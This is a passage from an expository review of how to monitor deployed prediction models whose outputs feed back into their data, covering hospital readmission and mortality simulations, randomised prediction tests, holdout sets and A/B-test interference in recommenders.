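The carry-over makes estimation possible. Suppose two users each watch four hours of cooking videos this week, but last week one watched two hours and the other six. The platform recommends more cooking videos to the second user because some of last week's recommendations carry over. Since both users watched the same amount this week, the difference in what they watch next week reflects the recommendations. Cheng and colleagues prove that shocks in two consecutive periods are enough to identify the effect if the shocks can take any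 value and the platform responds sufficiently to viewing. One shock is not enough in general, but it can be if the system is linear and the auditor observes more periods.

Without the carry-over, recommendations would depend only on current viewing, and the records would be as uninformative as those of the cruise control that always set the throttle to the same multiple of speed. The carry-over makes the records informative without an added test signal, as Gevers and colleagues found that more complex controllers do.

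The assumptions are demanding. Last week's viewing must affect next week's only through this week's viewing and recommendations, and the shocks must be independent over time. A month-long fashion for cooking breaks the second assumption, because it raises viewing and recommendations together for several weeks. This causes the same bias as a long hill does in the cruise control example.

Cheng and colleagues tested one of their estimators in a simulated recommender with 1,000 items on four topics and 2,000 users. Users gave an item one extra point if they had recently received another on the same topic. For one user and one topic, the estimated average rating under a regularly updated recommender was 4.74, compared with a true value of about 4.76. The estimate was further off with a version that did not update. These estimates used only one past period, although the users' memory lasted three.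 When they included all three, 751 time steps were too few to cover every combination of past ratings and recommendations, so they could not calculate the estimate.

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) instead uses the model's past predictions as inputs to a second model that predicts outcomes. This works only if the operator recorded those predictions when collecting the data, which many operators could start doing with little effort.

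Neither approach gives the loop term directly. Cheng and colleagues estimate how an action changes behaviour in the next period. To get the loop term from that estimate, an analyst would have to simulate a year without the model's outputs, then score the launch model on the simulated data. Small errors in the estimated effect could accumulate over the year, so a holdout is safer if the operator can run one.

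### Could control indices work for AI systems?

No published study appears to have applied the Harris index, or a comparable index of control performance, to a deployed prediction model or language model. The nearest work is on industrial control. In *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers*, Mallick, Boca de Giuli and colleagues (2026) monitor a predictive controller that can adapt by reinforcement learning, using a detailed simulation of a district heating network. They do not use the Harris index because it applies only to systems with one input and one output, no constraints and unchanging dynamics.

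A historical benchmark measures how far a set of features, such as cost and heat demand, lies from its values in a period of acceptable performance, taking account of how the features usually move together. Suppose cost and demand have a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average, as in a cold week, the squared distance is 4.2. If cost is that high while demand is average, the squared distance is 21, which suggests a fault. But if an unprecedented cold spell raises both to five standard deviations above average, the squared distance is 26, even though cost is still in line with demand. The benchmark therefore adjusts for familiar disturbances, but a new one can look like degradation.

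Research on language models has borrowed other ideas from control theory. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on whether inputs can steer a model, whether its internal state can be inferred from its outputs, and whether it is stable. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) reports that robustness and stability remain largely unanalysed for models that help to control physical systems, and calls for closed-loop benchmarks. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) uses variance as a warning sign alongside average scores, but doesn't compare it with the smallest achievable variance, as a control index would.

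The Harris index has several requirements that deployed AI may not meet:

| Requirement | Possible difficulty for a deployed AI |
|---|---|
| The loop steadies the quantity that the analyst measures | A hospital's loop reduces readmissions, while its monitoring team tracks accuracy |
| The delay is known and constant | Labels arrive at different times, and software releases can change the delay |
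| The response is roughly linear | Cut-offs and human decisions produce jumps |
| The system stays the same while records accumulate | Developers may update the model before there are enough records |

The delay is a particular problem for agents. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) defines control lag as the number of steps from when an anomaly is detected to when a corrective signal reaches the model. It argues that this lag depends on the harness, the software that surrounds the model and manages its context. A new harness can change the delay while the model stays the same, so an analyst would need the release histories of both.

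A deeper obstacle is that prediction models have no fixed minimum loss. The Harris index works because linear feedback cannot change the minimum variance. The closest equivalent for a prediction model would be the lowest loss any model could achieve on today's data, but the deployed model helps shape those data. In the lending example, this minimum is 0.210 before deployment and 0.188 once the stable model is in use. The stable model would score perfectly on an index that compared its loss with the current minimum, even though its use had lowered that minimum and raised defaults in the riskier group.

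The index is more promising for a correction mechanism, such as the one that adjusts the moderation service's threshold every day, which has a numerical target, a delay recorded in the release log and a small range of adjustments over which the response may be nearly linear. The index could also detect a failure that the three-term split misses, in which the model has not changed but the mechanism that should have adapted it has stopped working. The moderation service would still need enough daily figures from a period without major updates, and nobody has yet shown that a real service can supply them.

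## Simulation studies of monitoring under feedback

A hospital that cannot run a holdout can try to correct its ordinary records for the care its model prompts. Real records rarely show whether such a correction works, because nobody knows which treated patients would have been readmitted without treatment. A simulation can test the correction because it can generate each patient's outcome both with and without treatment. Feng and colleagues used simulated patients to compare six corrected ways of monitoring a readmission model with an uncorrected control chart.

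### How follow-up biases the predictive value

Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients whose risk of readmission would be 40 per cent without follow-up. Clinicians arrange follow-up for 80 per cent of them, which halves their risk. Of the 800 patients with follow-up, 160 are readmitted, and of the 200 without it, 80 are. The observed positive predictive value is therefore 24 per cent instead of 40, although the model has not changed.

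The hospital can't just add 16 points to the observed value, because the bias depends on what clinicians do. If they trust the model more and arrange follow-up for 90 per cent of flagged patients, the observed value falls to 22 per cent. The bias can also hide a real decline. If the untreated risk among flagged patients drops to 30 per cent while a staff shortage cuts follow-up to 40 per cent, the observed value is again 24 per cent. The observed negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who stay out of hospital, tends to be too high, because patients who go without follow-up are usually the healthier ones. This makes the model look better than it is, and a chart is slow to detect a decline.

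A simple remedy is to monitor only the untreated patients, whose outcomes no treatment has altered. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, mention this option. It gives the right answer in the example, 80 out of 200, but only because the clinicians treated all flagged patients alike. Suppose instead that half of the flagged patients are frail and that clinicians favour them:

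| Flagged patients | Untreated risk | Share with follow-up | Readmitted, of those without follow-up | Weight | Weighted readmissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 frail | 50% | 90% | 25 of 50 | 10 | 250 |
| 500 others | 30% | 70% | 45 of 150 | 3.33 | 150 |

The untreated patients now have a readmission rate of 70 out of 200, or 35 per cent, because few of them are frail. Inverse propensity weighting corrects for this imbalance. A propensity is a patient's chance of receiving a particular treatment. A frail patient has one chance in ten of going untreated, so each untreated frail patient counts as ten. The weighted total is 400 readmissions among 1,000 patients, which gives the true rate of 40 per cent.

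The correction works only if the analyst knows the propensities. If the records don't show who is frail, the analyst can only give every untreated patient a weight of 5, and the estimate remains 35 per cent (350 out of 1,000). This violates what statisticians call conditional exchangeability, the condition that among patients with the same records, the choice of treatment is unrelated to how they would fare. Propensities can also go out of date. If clinicians start arranging follow-up for 95 per cent of frail patients while the analyst keeps the old weights, the estimate falls to 27.5 per cent, and the clinicians' greater trust in the model looks like a decline in its performance. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the propensities as well.

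Weighting also requires positivity, which means every patient has some chance of each treatment. If clinicians treated 99 per cent of the frail patients, only five would go untreated, and one extra readmission among them would raise the estimate by 10 points. Even with the propensities in the table, the estimate from 1,000 flagged patients has a standard error of about 5 points, compared with 1.5 if nobody received follow-up. An accurate model makes the estimate less precise, because clinicians follow the model more closely and leave fewer flagged patients untreated.

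These conditions can fail in real data. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026), which concerns models that predict a patient's risk under a chosen treatment, reports that its data supported neither positivity nor exchangeability. Its main accuracy checks therefore assumed that the estimated treatment effects were correct, so these checks are partly circular.

A monitor only has to detect a change, so it can sometimes work even when its estimate of the level is wrong. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues show that unrecorded differences between treated and untreated patients are tolerable if they stay constant over time and the chart compares predictions with outcomes among similar patients. In the example, an estimate stuck at 35 per cent would still be a usable baseline as long as clinicians kept choosing patients in the same way.

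### Three criteria and two sources of data

The simulated model predicts two risks for each patient, one with follow-up and one without, so it has a positive and a negative predictive value for each option. Feng and colleagues' simplest criterion, which is also the easiest to interpret, requires the averages of all four values to stay above set thresholds.

A stricter criterion sets thresholds for particular subgroups. This can reveal a decline that does not show in the average, if the hospital has named roughly the right subgroups in advance. Setting these thresholds also takes more data before launch. If the hospital tests many subgroups, it must require stronger evidence from each to keep false alarms rare.

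The strictest criterion is that the model should not be over-confident about any kind of patient. A prediction is over-confident if it is more extreme than the true risk by more than some tolerance. With a tolerance of 2 points, a prediction of 70 per cent is over-confident if the true risk is 60 per cent, but not if it is 80. A prediction of 20 per cent is over-confident if the true risk is 30. For each patient, the chart compares the outcome with the risk the model predicted under the treatment the patient received. It needs no weights, because no patient has to represent others. However, an alarm is harder to interpret, because it may reflect a very small group or a model that was poorly calibrated from the start. The method also needs a model that predicts a risk for each treatment option, whereas many hospital scores, including Duke's, give each patient only one risk.

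Each criterion can use either ordinary records, in which clinicians choose the treatment, or data from patients whose follow-up the hospital randomises with known probabilities. The assumptions differ:

| Criterion | Clinicians choose | Hospital randomises |
|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values | Positivity, exchangeability and a preliminary study to estimate the propensities | Positivity, which the hospital can guarantee |
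| Subgroup predictive values | The same, though the hospital can give less weight to subgroups with little variation in treatment | Positivity |
| No over-confident predictions | Exchangeability | None |

### Results for the readmission model

Feng and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on 5,000 simulated patients and then left it unchanged. Their simulated clinicians followed its advice closely. If the model predicted that follow-up would lower a patient's risk by 50 points, the patient had a 95 per cent chance of receiving follow-up. The chance was 73 per cent in the randomised data, so even that assignment was weighted towards the model's advice.

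After 500 patients, the true risks suddenly changed. The researchers simulated twelve settings, in which the change was 10 or 20 points and affected outcomes either with follow-up or without it. It applied to all patients, a subgroup of 40 per cent that the charts tracked, or a subgroup of 35 per cent that they did not. Each chart had a limit intended to keep the chance of a false alarm at 10 per cent over 4,000 patients.

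The uncorrected chart raised the alarm soonest when the change affected everyone, but in other settings it could be among the slowest. It was fast in the first case partly because follow-up had lowered the observed positive predictive value before anything went wrong. A hospital that saw only the favourable settings might conclude that the chart needed no correction.

Among the corrected charts, the one for over-confidence was consistently the most likely to detect the change. Its advantage tended to be greater when the change was small or affected few patients. Neither of the other two criteria was consistently better than the other. The design favoured the over-confidence chart in one respect, because every simulated change moved the true risks towards 50 per cent, which makes confident predictions over-confident. But it also favoured the other charts, because the researchers set their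 limits in a way that made them more sensitive than normal.

Randomised data sped up detection when the change affected outcomes with follow-up, but slowed it when the change affected outcomes without follow-up. The simulated clinicians left most patients without follow-up, so ordinary records contained more information about that option than the randomised data did. Randomisation helped the two weighted criteria more, because it made the weights less extreme, and made little difference to the over-confidence chart.

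Feng and colleagues concluded that a hospital could reasonably use the over-confidence chart with ordinary records, perhaps after recalibrating the model, and so avoid both randomisation and the preliminary study. This advice depends heavily on exchangeability, which held in the simulation because the clinicians' choices depended only on the model's predictions. Real clinicians also use what they learn from talking to patients, so exchangeability may not hold in practice. For the weighted charts, the researchers also assumed that errors in the estimated propensities were negligible.

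All twelve changes were environment changes, because the outcomes shifted while the model stayed the same. A broken data feed could also make predictions over-confident, which would raise the same alarm. The correction removes the effect of follow-up from the chart, but it does not separate degradation from environment change. If the charts show that predictions fail only for patients with follow-up, the follow-up itself may have become less effective.

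### Models that retrain on outcomes they influenced

Feng and colleagues' main simulation kept the model fixed, but many operators retrain theirs. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated retraining in a self-fulfilling loop, using 31,269 intensive care records from a Boston hospital. In their scenario, a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, the clinician trusts it and gives only palliative care, and the patient dies. A wrong prediction of survival doesn't change the outcome, because the patient is treated and dies anyway.

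A simplified calculation shows how the error grows. Of 1,000 patients, 100 would die under normal care and 900 would live. The model wrongly flags 20 per cent of the 900, or 180 patients, and if clinicians trust it completely, all 180 die. The hospital retrains the model on these records and resets its threshold to flag 20 per cent of the recorded survivors. If the new model learns the records perfectly, then among the next 900 patients who would live, it flags the 180 who resemble those wrongly flagged before and 20 per cent of the remaining 720. Its true false positive rate rises to 36 per cent, and to 49 per cent after another round. Retraining on data changed by the model's own outputs has degraded the model, but the live records contain no false alarms because every flagged patient dies.

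Adam and colleagues found the same pattern with logistic regression, a simpler type of model, when they tested it on held-out patients whose outcomes the loop had not altered. The false positive rate rose with each update, while the AUC remained stable. The model still ranked patients in roughly the same order, but the threshold had moved. Feedback can also affect the AUC, however. With random forests and yearly updates, retraining gave a better AUC than leaving the model alone when there was no feedback, but a worse one when there was.

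The retraining method also mattered. Updating on only the newest records caused the fastest growth in false positives, while refitting on all the data, including the original training set, caused some of the slowest. Refitting on the past year's data was one of the worst choices, although earlier research had recommended it for coping with a new records system. An operator who retrains to keep up with environment change can therefore worsen the damage from the feedback loop.

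The growth slowed considerably when clinicians trusted the model less. Adam and colleagues also tried removing suspect records before retraining. Discarding every new patient the model had flagged worked best and removed almost exactly the false records. Discarding only the flagged patients the model was least confident about worked worse than discarding positive cases at random.

They suggest detecting such a loop by testing whether the true positive rate, the share of recorded deaths that the model had flagged, rises significantly after deployment. This test would catch the loop in their simulation, but a real improvement in the model or an easier mix of patients would also raise the rate. They describe the exercise as a worst-case analysis.

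Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, mostly assumed the opposite loop, in which acting on a correct alarm prevents the death. They used 130,000 intensive care admissions from the same Boston hospital and from the Mount Sinai system in New York. After each retraining, they reset the model's threshold to catch 90 per cent of deaths. In one example, treatment prevented only 5 per cent of the correctly predicted deaths, yet a single retraining cut specificity, the share of survivors the model does not flag, from 0.44 to 0.27. The journal version, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), reports a specificity loss of 9 to 39 per cent after one retraining.

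Part of that loss may come from a smaller assumption by Vaid and colleagues, that 1 per cent of the patients whom the model correctly cleared would die of neglect. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 would die, the figures in the example imply four or five prevented deaths and about four caused by neglect. Those few deaths among apparently healthy patients could lower the threshold considerably if the model must still catch 90 per cent of deaths. They report that retraining harmed models even without this assumption, but their main figures include it.

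The two teams simulated models that predict death, partly with records from the same hospital, but their feedback loops would move the recorded positive predictive value in opposite directions. It would rise under Adam and colleagues' main assumption, because false alarms come true, and fall under Vaid and colleagues', because correct alarms prevent deaths. Neither simulation can show which loop is closer to what happens in that hospital, since the researchers wrote the clinicians' behaviour into the code. Vaid and colleagues criticised earlier work for assuming unrealistic neglect and rigid obedience to the model. In the journal version of their own paper, they acknowledge that hospitals rarely know in advance how often clinicians will follow a model or how well its recommendations will work. A simulation can show that a monitoring method fails under a plausible loop, but a success may depend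 on which loop the researchers chose.

Vaid and colleagues also simulated models that affect one another. A model that helps prevent kidney injury also prevents some of the deaths that would have followed, and a mortality model built on the later records lost 8 to 15 per cent of its specificity. This is an environment change from the mortality team's point of view, although it is loop-induced for the hospital as a whole. When the two models ran at once, acting on one prediction could change the patient's condition and make the other prediction obsolete. At the highest adherence rate, this invalidated 5,841 of the 23,053 kidney predictions and 6,962 of the 23,053 mortality predictions.

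They tried two remedies for the damage from retraining: recording which predictions clinicians had acted on and dropping those patients from the training data. Neither fully restored performance. The journal version still concludes that hospitals may have to record model use if they want to keep building predictive models from their records. Such a log would also help with monitoring, because an analyst can't correct for actions taken on a prediction without knowing who acted on it.

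### Tests that adapt to a changing population

A monitor that reacts to every change in the population will raise many needless alarms. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that adjusts to mild changes in the inputs and raises an alarm when it cannot adjust. For each new case, the test calculates a p-value, roughly the share of reference cases on which the model made a larger error. If nothing has changed, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

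The test then works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. A gambler who starts with 1 unit and expects larger errors can multiply the stake by 1.5 − p after each case, where p is that case's p-value. When nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 1, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1 per cent. If the model gets worse and the p-values stay near 0.1, the multiplier is 1.4 and the stake exceeds 100 after 14 cases. The full method spreads its bets, so it can also detect errors that become unusually small.

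WATCH adapts by giving more weight to the reference cases that resemble current inputs. Prinster and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from age. If the hospital starts to receive more young adults, who are well represented in the model's data, WATCH adjusts the weights and raises no alarm. It does raise an alarm if patients are much older than those in the data, or if a new microbe appears that is especially dangerous to children. In the microbe case, a parallel test of the inputs alone finds no change in the patients' ages, so the two tests together indicate that the relationship between age and sepsis has changed.

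Prinster and colleagues tested detection speed on three public datasets to which they had added a harmful change. When the chance of ever raising a false alarm was limited to 1 per cent, WATCH took an average of 116 to 190 cases to detect the change, compared with 537 to 803 for a method that tracks the model's errors directly. Under a looser limit on false alarms, WATCH was clearly faster than the corresponding method on one dataset, at 143 cases against 193, and about as fast on the other two.

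None of these experiments included a feedback loop. If follow-up starts to prevent readmissions, patients with the same records have better outcomes than before, and WATCH would give the same diagnosis as for the new microbe. Finding out whether predictions affect outcomes requires an intervention, such as the test in *Actions Have Consequences* (2026).

According to a later correction to the WATCH paper, the general guarantee against false alarms holds only if new data do not depend on the order of past data, though they may depend on past data in other ways. A closed loop can break this condition. For example, clinicians who stop trusting a model after several recent mistakes are responding to the order of events, so the guarantee would not cover their hospital. The version used in the experiments makes the stronger assumption that cases are independent of one another before and after the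 change in inputs.

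## Trials that randomise the model's outputs

An operator can test for feedback by randomising some of the model's outputs. Suppose that half of a hospital's patients have a 40 per cent risk of readmission, the other half have a 10 per cent risk, and follow-up care, which flagged patients receive, halves both. If the model flags the high-risk half, 20 per cent of the flagged patients are readmitted, compared with 10 per cent of the others, so the care appears to do harm. If the hospital instead assigns flags by coin toss, both groups contain the same mix of patients. Then 12.5 per cent of the flagged patients are readmitted, compared with 25 per cent of the others, which correctly shows that the care halves the risk.

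Comparing flagged with unflagged patients doesn't isolate the flag's effect, because the flag depends on facts about the patient that also affect the outcome. A more accurate model makes this worse because it separates high-risk from low-risk patients more completely. Randomising the flag removes this dependence, even on unrecorded facts that statistical adjustment cannot account for. Randomisation is a form of excitation, the outside variation that control engineers add to a feedback loop.

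### Coin-flip predictions

In *Actions Have Consequences* (July 2026), Gower-Winter and Krempl describe a test called OPAB (Outcome Performativity A/B Detection). It gives each case a prediction of 0 or 1 by coin flip, records the outcome, and compares the two groups' outcome rates with a chi-squared test at the 5 per cent level. They intend it for use before deployment, while an operator is still collecting data to train a model.

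If the outcome rate is α0 after a prediction of 0 and α1 after a prediction of 1, the number of cases needed in each group is

N = χ² · [2(α0 + α1) − (α0 + α1)²] / [2(α0 − α1)²]

where χ² is the test's threshold, 3.841 at the 5 per cent level. Take outcome rates of 30 and 35 per cent. They add up to 0.65, so the top of the fraction is 1.3 − 0.4225 = 0.8775. The bottom is 2 × 0.05² = 0.005. The fraction is therefore 175.5, and multiplying by 3.841 gives about 674 cases per group.

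That figure is too low for planning a trial, although the paper presents it as the minimum for reliable detection. It is the N at which the chi-squared statistic, calculated from the expected counts, just reaches the threshold. In a real sample, the statistic will fall below the threshold by chance about half the time, so a trial of this size has roughly even odds of detecting the effect. An 80 per cent chance of detection, the usual standard for statistical power, requires about twice as many cases.

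| Outcome rates | Cases per group from the formula | Cases per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 50% | 46 | 94 |
| 30% and 35% | 674 | 1,380 |
| 10% and 11% | 7,219 | 14,750 |

Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for combinations of outcome rates that would take more cases to tell apart than the operator can include in the trial. In their simulations, these regions shrank as the number of cases per group rose from 10 to 10,000, but they never disappeared. A trial that finds no difference therefore rules out only the larger ones. With one rate at 30 per cent, the formula gives a 50 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 13 percentage points with 100 cases per group, 4 points with 1,000 and 1.3 points with 10,000.

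A loop is easier to detect if predictions change outcomes only when they are wrong, as in the one that Adam and colleagues simulated. If one wrong prediction in ten comes true and half the patients would otherwise die, the corresponding formula gives a sample size of only 192 cases per group, because coin-flip predictions are wrong half the time. An accurate deployed model rarely makes the mistakes that would reveal the loop. Gower-Winter and Krempl added such a loop to real datasets and compared OPAB with Adam and colleagues' own check, which tests whether the true positive rate has changed since deployment. OPAB detected the loop more consistently with a tenth of the data, though the comparison may be slightly unfair because Gower-Winter and Krempl had to rebuild the other check from its published description. In a hospital, however, using this method would mean telling clinicians at random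 that patients were going to die.

The one case study with real outcomes is harmless by comparison. It uses the Open Bandit dataset from ZOZOTOWN, an online fashion shop that placed some recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. Gower-Winter and Krempl treated left or right as the "prediction" and a click as the outcome. They found an effect in the menswear data (p = 0.014) but not in the womenswear data (p = 0.87). The correlation between position and clicks in menswear was only 0.004. When they drew random samples from the menswear data, the test detected the effect in 9 per cent of samples at N = 10,000 and 52 per cent at N = 100,000. This fits the formula, which gives a 50 per cent chance of detection at roughly N = 120,000 for a correlation that small.

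Discarding most of the non-clicks, so that clicks made up half of the data, raised the detection rate at N = 1,000 from 5 to 23 per cent. This reduces the amount of data to analyse but not the amount of randomisation, because the shop must still place a great many items at random to collect the clicks. The study also provides little evidence about models, since an item's position on a page is not a prediction about a shopper. The womenswear data were used as the example without feedback only because the test itself had found no feedback in them.

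OPAB compares averages, so it would miss a prediction that helped half the patients and harmed the other half equally. It is also a single test. An operator who repeated it every month at the 5 per cent level would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in twenty months. Using a stricter threshold for each test would lower that chance.

### Predictions that change who arrives

Predictions can also affect which cases a model receives later, as when a lender's approvals attract similar applicants. Gower-Winter and colleagues had earlier designed CheckerBoard detection for this kind of loop. A lender using it could divide applicants into a lower and a higher income band, approve everyone in the lower band and reject everyone in the higher one, then swap the two decisions after every 1,000 applications. If approval attracts similar people, each band's share of applications rises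 while the lender approves it and falls while the lender rejects it. A recession that brings in more low-income applicants would raise the lower band's share whether the lender was approving or rejecting that band.

The method compares the first and last cases of each trial period. For each class, it calculates how the density of correctly predicted cases and the density of wrongly predicted cases changed over the period. A Mann-Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two sets of values, then checks whether the two sets of changes differ.

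Gower-Winter and colleagues tested this on simulated streams of 100,000 cases, with 50 repetitions of each setting and a significance level of 0.01. By default, a trial period lasted 1,000 cases and the comparison used the first and last 100. The simulator drew cases from 200 clusters, and each prediction that matched a cluster's target made that cluster slightly more likely to supply later cases. The size of this increase set the strength of the feedback.

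The method reported feedback in 0 to 20 per cent of runs that had none, depending on the experiment. Gower-Winter and colleagues consider this low, but a test at the 0.01 level should give a false detection in only about one run in a hundred for each class. The extra false detections may come from the use of the Mann-Whitney test, which assumes that the two sets of values it compares are independent. In the pseudocode, one set is the change in the share of correct predictions in each period. If the other is the change in the share of wrong predictions, each of its values is the negative of one in the first set. That alone would raise the false detection rate from 1 to about 7 per cent per class. Most false detections involved only one of the two classes, so an operator could reduce them by requiring a detection in both, but would then miss loops that affect a single class.

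Longer trial periods made detection more likely because the feedback had more time to build up, but they also leave more time for outside changes. Sudden shifts in the simulated population did little harm until they came more than once per trial period, and then detection dropped sharply. Gradual shifts usually did little harm either, though Gower-Winter and colleagues constructed a case where a cluster drifts from one band into the next during a period and the method mistakes the drift for feedback. The schedule is also regular rather than random, so the method could make the same mistake with an outside cycle that matched the schedule, such as weekdays and weekends. Swapping the decisions at random times would guard against this.

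The method works poorly alongside a model that is already in use. When the real model predicted at random, it could take up to 75 per cent of the cases before detection fell much. The results were very different for a model with a fixed cut-off, which caused feedback of its own:

| Share of cases given to the cut-off model | Detection rate, wide bands | Detection rate, narrow bands |
|---|---|---|
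| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 25% | 58% | 100% |
| 50% | 4% | 12% |

The cut-off model always favoured the same clusters, until they dominated the stream and the mix of cases stopped changing. Perdomo and colleagues call this state performatively stable, and CheckerBoard detection cannot find a loop that has already reached it. The test may therefore come back negative for a model that has run for years and shaped its whole population. Gower-Winter and colleagues suggest starting with the checkerboard alone and gradually handing cases over to the model.

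The method was also tested on real datasets on water quality, loans and credit card fraud, with artificial feedback added. It detected the feedback almost perfectly in the water quality and loan data, except at the weakest strength. It failed at every strength on the fraud data, in which only 0.17 per cent of cases were fraudulent. Nobody knows how the simulated strengths compare with those in real systems, and the method has not been tested in one.

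Each band receives each prediction half the time, so about half of all predictions are wrong while the checkerboard sets them, or about 50,000 wrong decisions in 100,000 cases. OPAB's random predictions are wrong just as often, but OPAB can randomise a small share of the cases because it only follows what happens to each of them. CheckerBoard detection has to treat whole groups alike for long enough to change who arrives.

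### Withholding outputs instead of falsifying them

A holdout population receives no outputs from the current model, so nobody gets a deliberately wrong one. A clinician without a risk score can still rely on ordinary judgement, whereas a false score could mislead them. A holdout can also be smaller than a group in an evenly split trial. If everyone else receives the model's outputs and that group is very large, a holdout of about 690 people gives 80 per cent power to distinguish outcome rates of 30 and 35 per cent. An evenly split trial would need about twice as many people in each group.

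Those people still lose whatever benefit the model provides. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, work out how many a health service should hold out if it wants to retrain a model on their records. The total cost is

k1·n + k2(n)·(N − n)

where N is the number of patients, n is the number held out, k1 is the average cost of a patient without a score, and k2(n) is the average cost of a patient with a score from a model trained on n people. A very small holdout gives everyone else an inaccurate model, while a very large one leaves too many people without a score.

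Their example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For a population with 400,000 pregnancies over five years, one method gave an optimal holdout of 10,271 women (90 per cent confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438), or 2.6 per cent. Another gave 13,313, with almost the same expected number of cases. These figures come partly from synthetic data, because the original records are not public. If the model's squared error is inversely proportional to the size of the holdout, the best holdout grows only with the square root of the population. A service four times as large would then need to hold out twice as many women, which is half the percentage of its population.

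A holdout that is large enough for retraining may be too small for monitoring. If 2.4 per cent of the 10,271 women develop pre-eclampsia, the standard error of that rate is about 0.15 percentage points. The score would have to prevent about an eighth of all cases for a comparison with the other women to have a 50 per cent chance of detecting the benefit.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that going without a holdout can be the less ethical choice, since errors caused by feedback then reach the whole population instead of a small part of it. They prove that total harm grows at least in proportion to the population without a holdout, but can grow more slowly with one. The proof assumes that patients' true risks keep changing and that nobody can recover the untreated risks from other records. If a hospital recorded follow-up care well enough for the corrections that Feng and colleagues tested,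 the case for a holdout would be weaker. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also acknowledge that in some settings leaving even one patient without a score would be unacceptable.

*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways for the hospital to choose the holdout. A simple random sample represents the population best, but the hospital withholds scores from patients who never agreed to it. Asking for volunteers respects patients' choice, but volunteers differ from other patients, so the retrained model may serve under-represented groups badly. Consent also doesn't justify exposing volunteers to serious harm. Holding out whole hospitals or districts treats neighbours equally, but it creates a "postcode lottery" in which care depends on where patients live, and the few districts held out may not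 represent the country.

An advantage of randomising whole hospitals is that it limits contamination. Clinicians who see many scores may learn what produces a high one and apply this to patients without scores. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues do not regard this as a serious problem for retraining, because they count a lasting change in clinical habits as ordinary drift. It is more serious for monitoring, because the holdout then contains part of the loop's effect, which the three-term split would attribute to the environment.

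### Contamination through shared training data

Chislett and colleagues note that a holdout is easy to justify where predictions do not affect people's well-being, as with a model that predicts clicks on advertisements. Online services constantly run A/B tests, which give different versions of a system to randomly chosen groups of users. In these tests, contamination between groups is a greater difficulty than justifying the holdout. Jeunen (2023) points out in *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models* that the versions usually learn from pooled data, so one can affect the other's results.

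*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) gives the example of a video platform testing a new ranking formula that favours long videos. Users in the test group watch more long videos, and the platform adds their records to the training data for the models that both formulas use. The models' predictions then change for the control group too, even though its formula has not changed. Random assignment makes the two groups of users alike, but it does not stop data from one group affecting the predictions made for the other.

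Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error symbiosis bias. In their simplest model, it can reverse a result. Suppose a new recommender does 2 points better than the old one when both learn from the same data. But the new one keeps recommending familiar items, so its data add only 1 point to the performance of any recommender that learns from them, while the old one's data add 4. Replacing the old recommender everywhere would gain 2 points from the better algorithm but lose 3 from the less useful data, a net loss of 1 point.

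| Design | Estimated effect of the new recommender |
|---|---|
| True effect of a full switch | −1 |
| Ordinary A/B test, half the users in each group | +2 |
| Each version learns only from its own group | +0.5 |
| Random assignment of clusters, with 20% of learning between clusters | −0.4 |

Separating the data is not enough in this example, because each version then has only half as much data as it would after a full switch, which hurts the old version more. Assigning whole clusters of similar users to one version works better, as long as little learning carries over between clusters. The ranking can differ in other cases. In Brennan and colleagues' simulations of 100 users and 1,000 items, clustering reduced the bias least at the setting they highlight, and dividing both users and items between the versions reduced it most. In the worst cases, an ordinary test overestimated how often users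 accepted recommendations by nearly a factor of ten.

Brennan and colleagues also found signs of the bias in a large deployed recommender. The operator had promoted recently published content in a quarter of countries. Among the other countries, viewing of recent content was higher where users' viewing overlapped more with that of the countries that received the promotion. This is consistent with leakage through the training data, but it is a correlation across countries, and they do not present it as rigorous proof.

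*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) shows when an ordinary test picks the worse of two algorithms. The algorithms it studies must choose between exploring uncertain options and exploiting the one that has done best so far. An algorithm that never explores can get stuck on a poor option when it runs alone. In a test where the two algorithms share data, it learns from the other's exploration, while the other gets the poorer results that come with exploring, so the worse algorithm looks better. If the worse algorithm's fault is exploring too much, the test still picks the better one.

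Li and colleagues propose a check that uses the gradual rollout most companies already do. If overall performance falls as more users get the apparent winner, it is probably the worse version. In the example above, the average across all users falls from 4 points to 3.9 when a tenth of them have the new recommender and to 3.5 when half do, even though users who have it are always 2 points ahead of those who don't. But the check compares different weeks, so an environment change could produce the same fall. Raising and lowering the share of users with the new recommender several times would make that explanation less likely.

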